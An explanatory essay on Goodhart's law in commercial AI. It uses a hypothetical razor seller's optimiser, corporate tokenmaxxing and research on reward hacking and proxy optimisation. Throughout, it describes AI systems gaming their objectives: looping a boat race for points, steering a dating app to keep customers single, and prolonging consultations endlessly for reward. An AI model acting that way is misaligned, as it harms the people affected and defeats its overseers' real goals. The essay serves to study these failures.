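# When a Sales Target Replaces the Goal: Goodhart's Law in Commercial AI, from a Razor Seller's Optimiser to Engagement Ranking

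## What is the razor seller example, and what is Goodhart's law?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking what it measured once people use it as a target. The British economist Charles Goodhart proposed it in 1975, half as a joke, while writing about central banks and the money supply. Others have since applied it to exam results, hospital statistics and sales quotas, and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers apply it to software built to raise a number. Companies use a lot of this software, and they have to give it a target they can count, which is rarely exactly what they care about.

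### The razor seller

In a hypothetical example, a razor company wants to sell more razors by making a decent product and finding people who would be glad to have it. It gives an AI control of its advertising, prices and customer messages, and tells it to increase sales. The AI finds in the purchase records that single men buy more razors than married men, so it shifts advertising and discounts towards single men. This is ordinary marketing. But if the AI also runs a dating app that the company owns, it can increase sales by keeping men single, which nobody at the company asked it to do.

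The *intended goal* is what the people at the company want from the AI, including unwritten limits such as leaving customers' love lives alone, which hardly anyone would think to put in an instruction. Sales are a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for that goal. The *objective* is whatever quantity the company builds, trains or tells the AI to raise. Sales are both proxy and objective in this story, which is why people confuse the two terms. The company could have tracked sales as a proxy in monthly reports for years, but they became an objective only when it told the AI to raise them.

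The AI is an *optimiser*, a system that searches among possible actions for those that score highest on its objective. Simple arithmetic on the purchase records is enough to tilt it towards bachelors, without malice or any view about marriage.

*Engagement* is the user activity that a service records, such as clicks, replies, shares and time spent. Social media companies rely on it most, but the razor seller's software might well use clicks too, because a click comes within seconds of an advert and a sale may take days. Clicks would then stand in for sales, which already stand in for contented customers.

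### Why companies use proxies at all

The company would struggle to give the AI its real goal as a target, because "serve customers well over many years" is hard to measure. It would have to survey its customers repeatedly over several years, then work out how much of any change was due to its razors and how much to other causes, such as beards coming into fashion. Sales figures arrive every day and cost almost nothing to collect. They are also usually informative, because a company that sells bad razors will sooner or later sell fewer of them.

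In October 2026, an Amazon vice-president gave much the same explanation for a different number. Terkowitz (2026), in *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer*, told the company's software engineers that Amazon would rather judge them by long-term outcomes, but that these can come late and are hard to measure or to separate from other trends. So in some cases managers had counted what was easy to count, such as how much engineers used AI tools or how many code changes they made.

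### From the money supply to exam results

Central banks had the same difficulty in the early 1970s. They wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so many of them adopted targets for the amount of money in the economy. Money can be counted in several ways (cash alone, cash plus bank deposits, and so on), and each country picked the count that had until then moved most steadily with incomes, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of those relationships had broken down. Goodhart, who worked at the Bank of England at the time, describes this in a short entry, *Goodhart's law* (2018). He grants that the oil shock and a property boom and bust could explain some of the damage, but he was struck that it seemed worst in the counts that governments had chosen as targets. Gerald Bouey, governor of the Bank of Canada, reputedly said, "We did not leave the monetary targets; rather they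 left us."

At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart turned this into a rule that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The Reserve Bank of Australia, which held the conference, identifies his paper *Problems of Monetary Management: The U.K. Experience* as the law's first appearance. Goodhart calls the law a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation, and contrasts it with the Lucas critique, a more developed argument by the economist Robert Lucas. Lucas argued that people change their behaviour when a policy changes, so relationships observed under the old policy are a poor guide to the new one.

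He adds that the authorities who set a target also like to show that they have hit it, and may ignore it when the people they regulate manipulate the figures. Popular versions tend to leave this out. A sales director whose bonus depends on the razor figures is in the same position, and may not want to find out why they are so good.

Another possible explanation is luck. Each country chose the measure of money with the best record so far. Any best record is partly luck, so the chosen measure would probably have done somewhat worse later even if no one had targeted it. Later writers split Goodhart's law into variants partly because explanations like these differ so much.

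The best-known wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), about the auditing of British universities, that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". FORRT's *Goodhart’s Law*, an entry in a glossary for researchers, connects this to her discussion of examinations, where marks become less useful for distinguishing between students once high marks are expected. Strathern's sentence is catchier than Goodhart's, but it leaves out his qualifier "tend to" and is too strong if read literally. A shop assistant with a sales quota will usually just sell more razors, and the takings will remain a fair guide to how the shop is doing. It is more defensible to say that pressure on a measure tends to make it a less reliable guide to what it is meant to track.

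Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar view independently, and perhaps earlier. He presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in Hungary in May 1974, fourteen months before the Sydney conference. Campbell's law holds that the more people use a social statistic to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it was supposed to monitor. The claim about distorting the activity goes beyond Goodhart. One of Campbell's examples was school tests. When a school teaches to the test, its scores reveal less about its pupils, and it also teaches them worse. Similarly, the razor seller's sales figure can become a poorer guide to whether customers are content, while its treatment of them also gets worse.

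The management scholar Steven Kerr described a related problem with rewards in the same year as Goodhart. His article *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B* (1975) collects examples of organisations that reward one thing and hope for another. Universities, for example, hope for good teaching but promote people for their research. These organisations reward the wrong thing from the start and their staff respond sensibly, so the problem can arise without any statistical relationship collapsing. Kerr partly blamed managers' fondness for simple, countable standards. He also allowed for hypocrisy, since the people who hand out the rewards are sometimes getting exactly the behaviour they want, whatever they say in public.

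### Token counts at Amazon, Meta and Microsoft

The optimisers in these older examples are people, as they are in an example from 2026. Companies that sell access to AI language models commonly bill by the token, a piece of text about three-quarters of a word long. According to ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades* (2026), executives in Silicon Valley were promoting heavy token use as the mark of a strong employee. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, said something was wrong if an engineer paid $500,000 was not using $250,000 worth of tokens. People called the resulting habit "tokenmaxxing".

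At Amazon, an unofficial leaderboard called Kirorank ranked employees by their token use. Some reportedly tried to climb it by setting AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, to work on meaningless jobs (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Amazon warns against tokenmaxxing*). Amazon shut the board down on 29 May, according to the Miami Herald's *Amazon joins Microsoft in sending AI message to employees*. At Meta, an employee built a similar board, "Claudeonomics", to rank roughly 85,000 colleagues. *‘That doesn’t sound very healthy’* (Roytburg, 2026) puts its total at more than 60 trillion tokens in 30 days, or about 700 million per person. This average doesn't prove waste, since an agent may read the same long files many times and every reading counts.

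Amazon had told its employees that token counts would not figure in their performance reviews, but several told the *Financial Times* that they worried managers were watching anyway. A measure can therefore become a target just because people suspect it is one. An engineer at Microsoft told The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* that they had no interest in topping the leaderboard and padded their count only to avoid looking like someone who used AI too little. The padding included asking the AI questions that the company's documentation already answered, which took ten times as long as looking them up, and having it prototype features that the engineer never meant to build. This made the count less informative and the work slower, as Campbell had warned.

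There is little evidence of how much of the token use was padding. It consists mostly of what individual employees told reporters, and neither Roytburg nor Osmonbekov gives a figure for the share that went to make-work. Token use also kept some value as a measure. Terkowitz warns his engineers about token use "as a target instead of a measure", but says that such metrics still correlate well with the results Amazon cares about and should continue to do so for some time. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, said that his best engineer was spending the equivalent of his salary on tokens and was five to ten times as productive as a result. But Business Standard's *Beyond tokenmaxxing* reports that Uber had used up its annual budget for AI coding by April, and that its president, Andrew Macdonald, said it was difficult to connect higher AI use with the number of useful features that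 reached customers.

These reports are compatible because heavy AI use goes along with more output when people have found something useful to do with it, but not when they are chasing a rank. A token count cannot separate the two groups. Terkowitz in effect concedes this when he asks managers to check whether their heaviest users' output has risen to match their use. Amazon has not dropped the metrics or capped anyone's use, as The Indian Express' *Amazon discourages employees from ‘tokenmaxxing’ as AI usage drives up costs* (2026) points out.

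### Three faults that look alike

People say "the AI optimised the wrong thing" about at least three different situations, and it matters which one they mean.

In the razor seller example as told so far, the company chose a bad objective, and the AI delivered the sales it was asked for. AI researchers call this behaviour specification gaming or reward hacking. A standard example is a program that the AI company OpenAI trained on a boat-racing game in 2016. The program looped through three targets instead of finishing the race because looping scored more points.

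A system can also learn an objective that differs from the one its makers gave it, which researchers call goal misgeneralisation. Suppose the razor company trains its AI on records from years when nearly all the growth in sales came from single men. The AI may learn to pursue single men instead of sales. Both objectives earn the same score during training, so the company can't tell from the sales figures which one the AI has learned. If married men then start shaving their heads, the AI goes on advertising to single men while sales fall. A fall like this helps distinguish the problem from a badly chosen objective, where sales rise while the company's intended goal suffers. Rewording the instruction would help a company that had asked for the wrong thing, but it might do nothing about an AI that had learned to pursue single men.

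The directors might instead read a report showing that their AI keeps customers single, look at the profits, and leave it running. The proxy then still matches what the firm wants, which is money, and the customers are harmed. This is Kerr's hypocrisy, and it is more a job for regulators, courts and shareholders than for engineers. From outside, though, it can look just like an honest mistake, because the adverts, messages and sales are the same. Telling the two apart means finding out what the managers knew and when, which usually takes internal documents or testimony.

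Roytburg notes that Amazon, Microsoft and Meta are all heavily invested in the technology they were urging their staff to use, so they may have welcomed high token counts for their own sake. Amazon's decision to close its leaderboard amid concern about computing costs is evidence against this, at least for Amazon from May onwards.

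## How could a sales system come to favour single men?

The marketing software that could tilt the razor seller's budget towards single men works in a cycle. The company keeps records of who bought what and when. A *model*, a formula fitted to these records, predicts how much more each man will spend if he gets an offer. A spending rule then sends offers to the men with the largest predicted increase. Some weeks later, the company adds the new sales to its records and refits the model, which engineers call retraining.

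People do the same thing by hand. Google's *About demographic targeting*, a help page for advertisers, gives the fictional example of Marc, who advertises for a financial institution. He finds that middle-aged customers make the largest first deposits, so he raises his bids for people aged 35 to 54. The razor seller's AI does the same for many more groups, without a person looking at each one.

### A worked example

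Every number in this example is invented. The company has 1,000 male customers. The 400 single men each spend $60 a year on blades and the 600 men with partners each spend $40, so each group brings in $24,000 and total revenue is $48,000. An offer raises a man's spending by 10% for one year, which is $6 for a single man and $4 for a man with a partner. The company can afford 100 offers.

If the system divides 100 offers in proportion to the size of each group, 40 go to single men and 60 to men with partners, and the offers bring in $480. If it sends all 100 to single men, they bring in $600. An offer to a single man brings in $6, only 50% more than the $4 from an offer to a man with a partner, but the rule still sends every offer to single men because each one sent elsewhere brings in $2 less.

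This result depends on how much more men buy when they receive an offer. If the offer raised the spending of men with partners by 20% instead of 10%, each offer to them would bring in $8, and the same rule would send them all hundred offers. Single men would still be the company's best customers but would get no offers, because they would make most of their purchases anyway. A company that ranked customers by past spending, which is easier to calculate, would send the offers to single men by mistake.

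Retraining can increase the system's bias towards single men. After a year of offers, a hundred of the single men spend $66 instead of $60, which raises the average for all single men to $61.50. The gap between the groups has grown from $20 to $21.50, and a carelessly built model will treat the extra $1.50 as a trait of single men, although the company's own offers caused it. The records also contain no recent offers to men with partners, so the company would not find out if those men became more responsive to discounts. To check, it could send ten of the hundred offers to men with partners every year, whatever the model predicts, which would cost $20 in this example.

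### Do single men really buy more razors?

There appears to be no public survey or official series that gives razor spending or shaving frequency by marital status, so the premise of the story is untested. The available figures group men by facial hair or age, or cover all men together. LendingTree's *No Shave November*, which reports an October 2021 survey of about 2,000 Americans, found that men with facial hair spent $49 a month on grooming products and clean-shaven men spent $35. Mintel's *"No Shave November" year round* found that 41% of American men who use shaving products did not shave daily, including about half of those aged 18 to 24 and about half of those aged 45 to 54. Maxim's *Beard-Loving Millennials Are Killing the Razor Industry* repeats a CNN report that men in developed markets cut back from 3.7 shaves a week to 3.2 over about a decade.

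Official statistics cover single people separately but give little detail on razors. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes spending tables for single men, such as *Consumer units of single males by age of reference person*. Its series for single consumers with one earner, in FRED's *Expenditures* (2025), combines all personal care products and services, so haircuts and razor blades fall under the same figure. Inside Retail's *Are single people the most overlooked demographic* says that, in general, single people do not necessarily spend very differently from couples, and that the larger gaps are between single men and single women.

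Either single men or men with partners could plausibly buy more blades. A single man may shave more because he is going on dates. But a man with a partner may shave because the partner dislikes stubble (about one man in six told LendingTree that he had argued with a partner about his facial hair), or he may buy blades for two people. If men with partners bought more, the same software would favour them, and a company with enough influence over its customers' lives would gain by encouraging them to marry. The company would still be meddling in their relationships uninvited, even if encouraging marriage sounds nicer than discouraging it.

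### When the records have no field for marital status

Few people tell a razor company whether they are married, but the AI could get the information from an advertising platform. According to Search Engine Land's *Detailed demographics in Google Ads*, Google lets advertisers target people who are single, in a relationship or married. Google's *Personalized advertising* policy forbids this in the United States and Canada for certain products and services, including housing and jobs, but not for razors.

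Such labels are partly guesses. According to Google's *Frequently asked questions*, someone who searches for toddlers' nappies may be put in the category "Parents of toddlers". In another of Google's examples, Google may put the browser of a gardener called Sarah in the "female" category because she visits sites whose readers are mostly women. A "single" label assigned this way would mean something closer to "browses like a single person".

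A company can also guess marital status from its own sales records. In *Fusing Multifaceted Transaction Data for User Modeling and Demographic Prediction*, Resheff (2017) already treated it as established that purchase history can predict marital status. In *Predicting Multiple Demographic Attributes with Task Specific Embedding Transformation and Attention Network*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2019) tried it on 56,028 members of a Korean loyalty scheme. The records listed which of 494 companies each member had paid, and how much, but not the items bought. The researchers' model predicted gender, age group and marital status from these records.

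For new customers, the model got 28.6% of the labels wrong, compared with 34.4% for always guessing the most common answer. This modest gain covers the three traits together, so the error for marital status alone is unclear. Four in five members were single, so always guessing "single" would have been right about 80% of the time. The model did use at least one clue that a person might have missed. To the researchers' surprise, a cosmetics brand weighed heavily in its predictions of marital status.

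The razor seller can profit from a model that is often wrong about individual men. Suppose the model picks out a hundred men, of whom 70 are single and 30 have partners. Sending them the offers brings in $540, halfway between the $480 from spreading the offers evenly and the $600 from knowing exactly who is single. Single men make up 40% of the customers, so the model beats spreading the offers evenly whenever more than 40% of the men it picks are single.

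Other data, such as conversations with a customer service chatbot, may reveal more. In *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) removed messages in which 1,057 ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan described themselves, then had a language model guess the users' traits from the rest. It did well on country and fairly well on gender, but its mistakes followed stereotypes. It treated technical topics as a sign that the user was a man, and it classified half of the women as men. In *When Ads Become Profiles*, Chen, Tag and colleagues (2025) had a model guess traits such as education and party preference using only the adverts that 891 Australians saw on Facebook. Its guesses were more accurate than those based on census figures. Neither team tested marital status. If guesses about marital status had similar errors, the razor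 seller would give the discount to men who fit a stereotype of the bachelor, including some husbands.

A person's network of friends also gives clues about their relationships. *Dispersion* measures the extent to which two people's mutual friends don't know one another. Mutual friends tend to be strangers to one another when a wife knows her husband's colleagues, cousins and old schoolmates. *Romantic Partnerships and the Dispersion of Social Ties* (2013) reports that among married Facebook users, this measure identified the spouse better than a model trained on messages, comments, profile views and shared photos. Identifying the spouse of someone already known to be married is easier than the razor seller's task. It also requires a map of friendships, which a social network has but a razor company doesn't.

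The AI can favour single men without ever guessing who is single, because its model predicts spending. If men who order one toothbrush at a time respond well to offers, and most of those men are single, the offers will go mostly to single men. Deleting the marital status field would do little to prevent this. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about Facebook, whose owner, Meta, removed several sensitive targeting options in 2022. They cite earlier audits in which advert delivery still varied with people's private traits, even when the settings were neutral.

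### Gillette's birthday razors

The razor brand Gillette has for years posted free razors to young Americans around their eighteenth birthday. The idea, according to Business Insider's *Gillette has been accidentally sending 'Welcome to Manhood' packages to women*, is that a man whose first razor is a Gillette will stay with the brand. Business Insider called the mailing new in 2017, but Rowen (2017), in *Gillette's odd promo delivers some very weird results*, found traces of it going back at least 11 years. In a comment on the article, one reader said he had received his razor in the 1990s and had bought Gillette blades ever since.

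Rowen became interested when his 80-year-old mother received a razor and a note wishing her a happy 18th birthday. Her grandson had turned 18 a few weeks earlier but had never lived at her address. The family's best guess was that the boy's mother had bought a crib while staying there with him as a newborn, nearly 17 years before, though the dates don't quite fit. Other razors went to teenage girls and to women of 50. Gillette said on its website that recipients were "randomly chosen from the personal data we already hold". That data had probably come from several sources.

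Gillette used limited data to find people with a trait it could not observe directly, then offered them better terms than it offered anyone else. Its marketers, rather than any software, recognised that giving away a razor today may lead to decades of blade sales. They could not increase the number of men who turned 18.

The mailing also seems to have lacked the last part of the cycle. One commenter on Rowen's article, Doug Garnett, complained about companies that set up such programmes without any feedback on their accuracy. Another, Ken Lonyai, said it was hard to judge the promotion without knowing how many recipients became customers. Sales records stay the same whether an 80-year-old or an 18-year-old throws the razor away, so Gillette could not tell from sales alone whether a razor had gone to the wrong person or to a teenager who wasn't persuaded. Most of the commenters thought the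 mistakes hardly mattered because a stray razor costs so little, but that low cost also gives a company little reason to correct them.

### Amazon's "About You" page

In May 2026 Amazon gave its American customers a page called "About You", which lists personal details that the company uses to choose recommendations. Amazon says it personalises shopping using purchases, searches, saved lists, product reviews and conversations with its shopping assistant, Alexa for Shopping. A customer later posted a screenshot of her page, which described her as having flat buttocks. The post spread widely, and other customers checked their own pages. Fox 5 DC's *What does Amazon actually think of you* listed entries such as "Cannot keep real plants alive" and "Husband has skinny legs".

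The entry about the husband's legs also records that the customer is married. Amazon may not have needed statistics to learn this. *A les fesses plates*, an article on the French technology site Clubic, mentions a customer who found details from his own product reviews on his page. A woman who writes in a review that trousers hang loosely on her husband has revealed both his build and her marriage. Clubic also reports that a Business Insider journalist's page gave the wrong first name for the journalist's partner. The Israeli news site ynet describes a man who was surprised to read on his page that he had a baby.

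These screenshots are weak evidence of what Amazon can infer. Customers can type in details about themselves, and Engadget's *How to find your Amazon 'About You' page* says they can also paste in what another AI assistant knows about them. PPC Land's *Amazon Rufus "Tell us about you" ties search results* describes an earlier Amazon feature that also asked shoppers to say who they were. Clubic repeats a warning from the technology site XDA that some of the viral posts were probably jokes made with AI. XDA's own staff found more ordinary entries, such as a preference for Pampers, and ynet's reporters found one saying they probably liked Greek yogurt.

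Amazon says it uses the details to personalise shopping, which is like finding single men in the razor example. None of these reports shows Amazon charging married and single customers different prices. Customers can remove an entry, but Engadget warns that this may not delete the purchase or review behind it. A model trained on those purchases could still treat a married customer as married after the entry is removed.

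European rules require Amazon to declare how it profiles customers. According to Clubic, the company stated in March 2026 that to personalise its European shops it infers only which product categories a customer has never looked at but might like. Even those inferences could hint at marital status, since a person to whom a shop recommends anniversary gifts is probably not single. For advertising, Amazon's *2026 profiling report annex 2* (2026) describes one method in which the company defines an interest category and a membership rule, then assigns a device to that audience when its user's data meet the rule.

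### What it would take to make more men single

Suppose that thirty of the razor seller's customers with partners become single and begin to buy like single men. Each spends $20 more a year, so revenue rises by $600, the same amount the company would get from sending all hundred offers to single men. If the objective counts one year of sales, the break-ups and the offers score the same. Over three years the offers still bring in $600, because their effect ends after the first year, while the break-ups bring in $1,800 if the men stay single. Ten break-ups would match the offers over that period. If half of the newly single men found new partners each year, the thirty break-ups would still bring in $1,050. The company could also reach $1,800 by repeating the offers every year, but it would have to pay for them three times.

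A system's *horizon* is how far ahead its objective counts the results of an action. A longer horizon is usually good for a business, because it discourages tricks that annoy customers later. In this example it makes break-ups score higher, because the objective counts the later sales but not the harm to the men and their partners.

A high score is not enough to make something happen, however, because the system also needs a way to bring it about. Its *action space* is the set of things it can do, such as choose an advert or set a price. The three behaviours require quite different actions.

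| | Finding single men | Giving them better terms | Making more men single |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Purchases, plus anything that goes along with being single | The same, plus men's responses to past offers | Whose relationships ended and when, and what those men bought before and after |
| Action space | Choosing who sees an advert | Setting discounts or prices for individual men | Something that affects relationships, such as control of a dating app |
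| Horizon | Days or weeks are enough | Until the next purchase, or a year in this example | More than a year before it beats the offers in this example |
| Feedback | Clicks or sales after an advert | Sales to men who got an offer, compared with similar men who did not | Extra sales that the system can trace to something it did months earlier |

An ordinary advertising model can find single men and, if the company lets it set discounts, offer them better terms. It normally cannot make more men single, because it chooses adverts, audiences and amounts of money, and razor discounts seem unlikely to end many marriages.

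The company would also need different evidence to profit from break-ups than to profit from finding single men. Finding single men is profitable if they respond more to offers for any reason, but break-ups are profitable only if being single *causes* men to buy more. Suppose single men buy more only because they are younger. Sending them offers still works, but a 45-year-old won't buy more when his marriage ends, because his age hasn't changed. Sales records that only compare single men with married men can't show whether being single is the cause.

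Even if being single causes men to buy more, the effect would be hard to detect. Suppose the system does something to all 600 men with partners, and thirty split up as a result. Average spending across the 600 rises by $1 a year, whereas an offer to a single man raises his by $6. If spending varies equally in both groups, detecting the smaller effect would take about 36 times as many men, because an effect one-sixth the size requires six squared times the sample. Advertising systems also commonly credit an advert only with sales in the following days or weeks, which would miss most of the gain from break-ups. A system that can reason from general knowledge might not need records of break-ups and later sales, since it could guess that single men shave for dates.

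The dating app makes the biggest difference, because with it the AI no longer has to break up couples. Keeping a man single when he would otherwise have found a partner is worth the same $20 a year, and the app already decides whom he meets. If the company links the app's records to its razor sales and rewards the AI for those sales over several years, the AI could try two ways of ranking matches and keep whichever sold more razors. That might be the one that introduces men to slightly less suitable people, which would look to the engineers like a small change to a ranking formula.

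## Why does a proxy fail when a system pushes hard on it?

Even before the razor company buys a dating app, an AI that only picks its adverts can raise the sales figure while giving the company less of what it wants. This can happen for several unrelated reasons. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

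### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Regressional* failure comes from noise, such as the luck that may have made the central banks' chosen measures of money look better than they were. If the AI runs 100 adverts for a week each and keeps the one that sells the most, that advert probably had a good week, perhaps because payday fell in it, and will sell less afterwards. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental variant, since every inexact measure contains some noise.

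*Extremal* failure happens when the optimiser leaves the range in which people saw the proxy work. Among men who buy between two and ten blades a month, those who buy more may well be happier with the product. But a man who buys 200 a month is reselling them or has forgotten to cancel several subscriptions, so his purchases no longer show how happy he is. An AI that looks for ways to produce more customers like him will find that forgotten subscriptions raise sales. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar pattern in language models, where a high score goes with real quality early in training but the link breaks down in unfamiliar territory.

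*Causal* failure happens when the optimiser changes the proxy without changing whatever made it informative. An example is the earlier case in which single men buy more only because they are younger. Suppose that, of the 1,000 customers, the 300 men under 30 spend $76 a year each and the 700 older men spend $36, with or without a partner. If 240 of the younger men and 160 of the older men are single, single men spend $60 on average and men with partners $40, as before. Being single therefore predicts higher spending, but sales would not rise if thirty older men left their partners. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. One of their examples is a teacher who changes pupils' marks, which teaches the pupils nothing.

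*Adversarial* failure comes from other people with goals of their own. If word gets round that single men receive a discount, some husbands will claim to be single, and the label will become less predictive. The engineers who padded their token counts did much the same. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention the story, possibly a legend, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people started breeding cobras to collect it.

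These variants often occur together but need different remedies. More data would help the company recognise a lucky week, but it would not help with the husbands, who would supply more false data.

### How much of a high score is real?

The size of the regressional effect depends on how much the errors vary compared with the true values. Suppose each advert's score is its true value, measured from the average advert, plus an independent error, and that values and errors both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An advert that scores 3 then has an expected true value of 1.5, because value and error vary equally and so each accounts, on average, for half of the score. If the errors had half the standard deviation of the values, the expected true value would be 2.4, and if they had twice the standard deviation, it would be 0.6.

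In general, the real share of the score is the square of the correlation between score and true value (*Photons = Tokens*, 2026). The paper calls the rest "pure gaming", though it may be plain luck. It also shows that the best score among N candidates grows very slowly as the search gets longer, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of N. In the example, the best of 100 adverts scores about 3.5 on average and is worth about 1.8. The best of 10,000 scores about 5.4 and is worth about 2.7.

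A company that bases its budget on the score will therefore be more disappointed after the longer search, but it will have a better advert. Under these assumptions, selecting harder never does harm.

### Errors with heavy tails

The bell curve matters here because it makes very large errors almost impossible. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, extreme values are much less rare. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers an optimiser that accepts only options scoring above a threshold, which keeps rising. It proves that if the errors are heavy-tailed and independent of the true values, and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, the expected true value of the accepted options eventually returns to the average of all options, the same as choosing at random. If the errors are independent and have a light enough tail, and there is no limit to how good an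 option can be, the expected true value rises without limit.

If the errors in the advert example came from a Cauchy distribution instead of a bell curve, half of them would still be smaller than 1, but about one in 160 would be larger than 100. A score of 3 would then imply an expected true value of about 0.7, a score of 10 about 0.2, and a score of 100 about 0.02. Beyond a certain point, the expected true value falls as the score rises, because a very high score is most likely the result of a mistake. Sales records could plausibly contain mistakes like this, for instance if the software credits a barber chain's bulk order to an advert that the chain's buyer happened to see.

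Developers often train language models to score highly on a *reward model*, a program that predicts how people would rate an answer. They usually add a penalty for straying too far from the original model's behaviour. Kwa and colleagues show that this penalty may not help when the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, because the language model can get an enormous score from a few rare, extreme answers while behaving normally the rest of the time. When the researchers ran tens of thousands of text samples through open reward models, the scores looked mostly light-tailed, which is somewhat reassuring.

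But earlier experiments had found that true quality fell as training continued, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues think independence is the assumption that fails. To adapt one of their examples to adverts, suppose the AI measures excellent and terrible adverts precisely but is often badly wrong about mediocre ones. The highest scores will then go to mediocre adverts, even though no error is heavy-tailed.

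*Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) draws on later mathematical work that compares the tail of the gap between proxy and goal with the tail of the goal. Optimisation stays useful while the goal has the heavier tail. As the gap's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, further optimisation becomes useless and then harmful, and in some cases the expected true value falls without limit. The proofs cover only particular families of distributions, so the order of these stages is better established than the point at which any real system would move from one to the next.

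### Ten units of effort

A company could measure sales perfectly and still have a problem, because sales don't capture everything it wants. Suppose it has ten units of effort to divide between revenue *r* and customer welfare *w*, and wants to maximise √r + √w. The square roots mean that each extra unit of either adds less than the one before. The AI's objective includes only *r*.

| Revenue effort (r) | Welfare effort (w) | What the company truly wants (√r + √w) |
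|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 4.00 |
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 |

If the company starts at r = 1, the AI's first moves raise true utility, because the company had been neglecting revenue. True utility peaks at r = 5 and falls back to its starting level at r = 9. The last unit then lowers it by 0.84, more than the previous four units combined. Revenue rises at every step, so the company can't use it to find the turning point.

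*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a more general result, using a model in which a person cares about several attributes of the world but gives a robot an objective that includes only some of them. More of any attribute is better, but resources are limited, so the robot must eventually trade one attribute for another. The robot raises its objective as far as it can, and nobody revises the objective along the way.

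Their first theorem is that if the robot settles into a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. If a missing attribute were above its minimum, the robot could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise an attribute that is in its objective, so it would not yet be in a final state. This happens even if the robot has no hostility to customer welfare, as long as it has another use for the resources.

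Minimising the unmentioned attributes may not be a disaster, since they might matter little. The second theorem gives two conditions under which true utility ends up below any chosen level. The first, *compactness*, means roughly that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a result that is either impossible or bad. The second is that at least one unmentioned attribute can fall far enough. Compactness holds, for example, when the benefits and costs of the attributes add up, costs always rise at or above some minimum rate, and the benefit from each extra unit of resources shrinks towards zero.

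Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a content feed whose designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers put only revenue and engagement quality into the objective. True utility rises, levels off and then drops, and the same happens whichever two attributes they choose. An even split would give 5 of each attribute, for a total of 20. If diversity and well-being cannot fall below zero, the feed that maximises revenue and engagement quality gets about 7.1 of each, for a total of 14.1.

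### What does the theorem leave out?

The philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, accepts the first theorem but thinks compactness is the wrong condition for the second. In one way it is too weak, because the theorem shows that optimisation would do great harm if some unmentioned attribute could fall far enough, and in a real case that attribute may reach its minimum first. Neth gives an example with two equally valuable goods, such as happiness and beauty, which require steeply more resources as their quantities rise. An optimiser that counts only happiness ends with about 4.25 of it and no beauty. Compactness holds whether someone began with 3 of each good or 2 of each, but the first person clearly loses, going from a total of 6 to about 4.25, while the second gains slightly, going from 4 to about 4.25.

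It is also too strong, because it excludes any true utility with a lower limit. Proxies can surely fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

Neth prefers two other conditions. *Minimal Balance* holds if every best achievable state has at least one of the things the proxy omits above its minimum. A system that maximises the proxy will then miss the best outcome, though it may still improve on the present. *Actual Balance* holds if some omitted thing is above its minimum today, and every achievable state that puts it at its minimum is worse than today. A system that maximises the proxy will then eventually leave people worse off than they were when it started.

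The razor company meets Actual Balance if it starts at r = 1, because its true utility falls from 4.00 to 3.16. It would not meet Actual Balance if it started by using only four of its ten units, two on revenue and two on welfare. Its true utility would then start at 2.83, and the AI would raise it to 3.16 even while reducing customer welfare to nothing.

Actual Balance comes close to assuming the harm it is supposed to explain, but it is still useful because it replaces a question about the shape of utility functions with one that a company can try to answer, which is whether it would be worse off than today if its customers' welfare were as low as it could go. For most companies that hope to keep their customers, the answer is probably yes. Neth points out that none of these results includes a time scale for the harm. If an AI took three centuries to exhaust its customers' goodwill, the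 problem would not be urgent.

### Rewarding the consultation instead of the sale

Companies often reward steps that lead to a sale, such as a click or a conversation with a shopping assistant. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) proves, for an imaginary world with three states, that a small reward for a step can ruin the whole result. This example is easy to restate in terms of razors.

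Suppose a customer has no interest in razors, but each day there is a 1 in 100 chance that he becomes interested. He then spends a day consulting the company's AI, which costs the company $1. If the AI ends the consultation there, he buys a durable razor the next day, at a profit of $20, and loses interest again. The AI can instead prolong the consultation indefinitely. Selling promptly earns the company $19 every 102 days on average, or about 19 cents a day. An endless consultation loses it $1 a day, which is the worst possible outcome.

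The company knows that consultations lead to sales, so it encourages them. It now credits the AI with $1 for each day of consultation, a twentieth of the profit on a razor, instead of charging it $1. Selling promptly now scores $21 every 102 days, about 21 cents a day, while an endless consultation scores $1 a day. The AI therefore never lets the customer buy anything.

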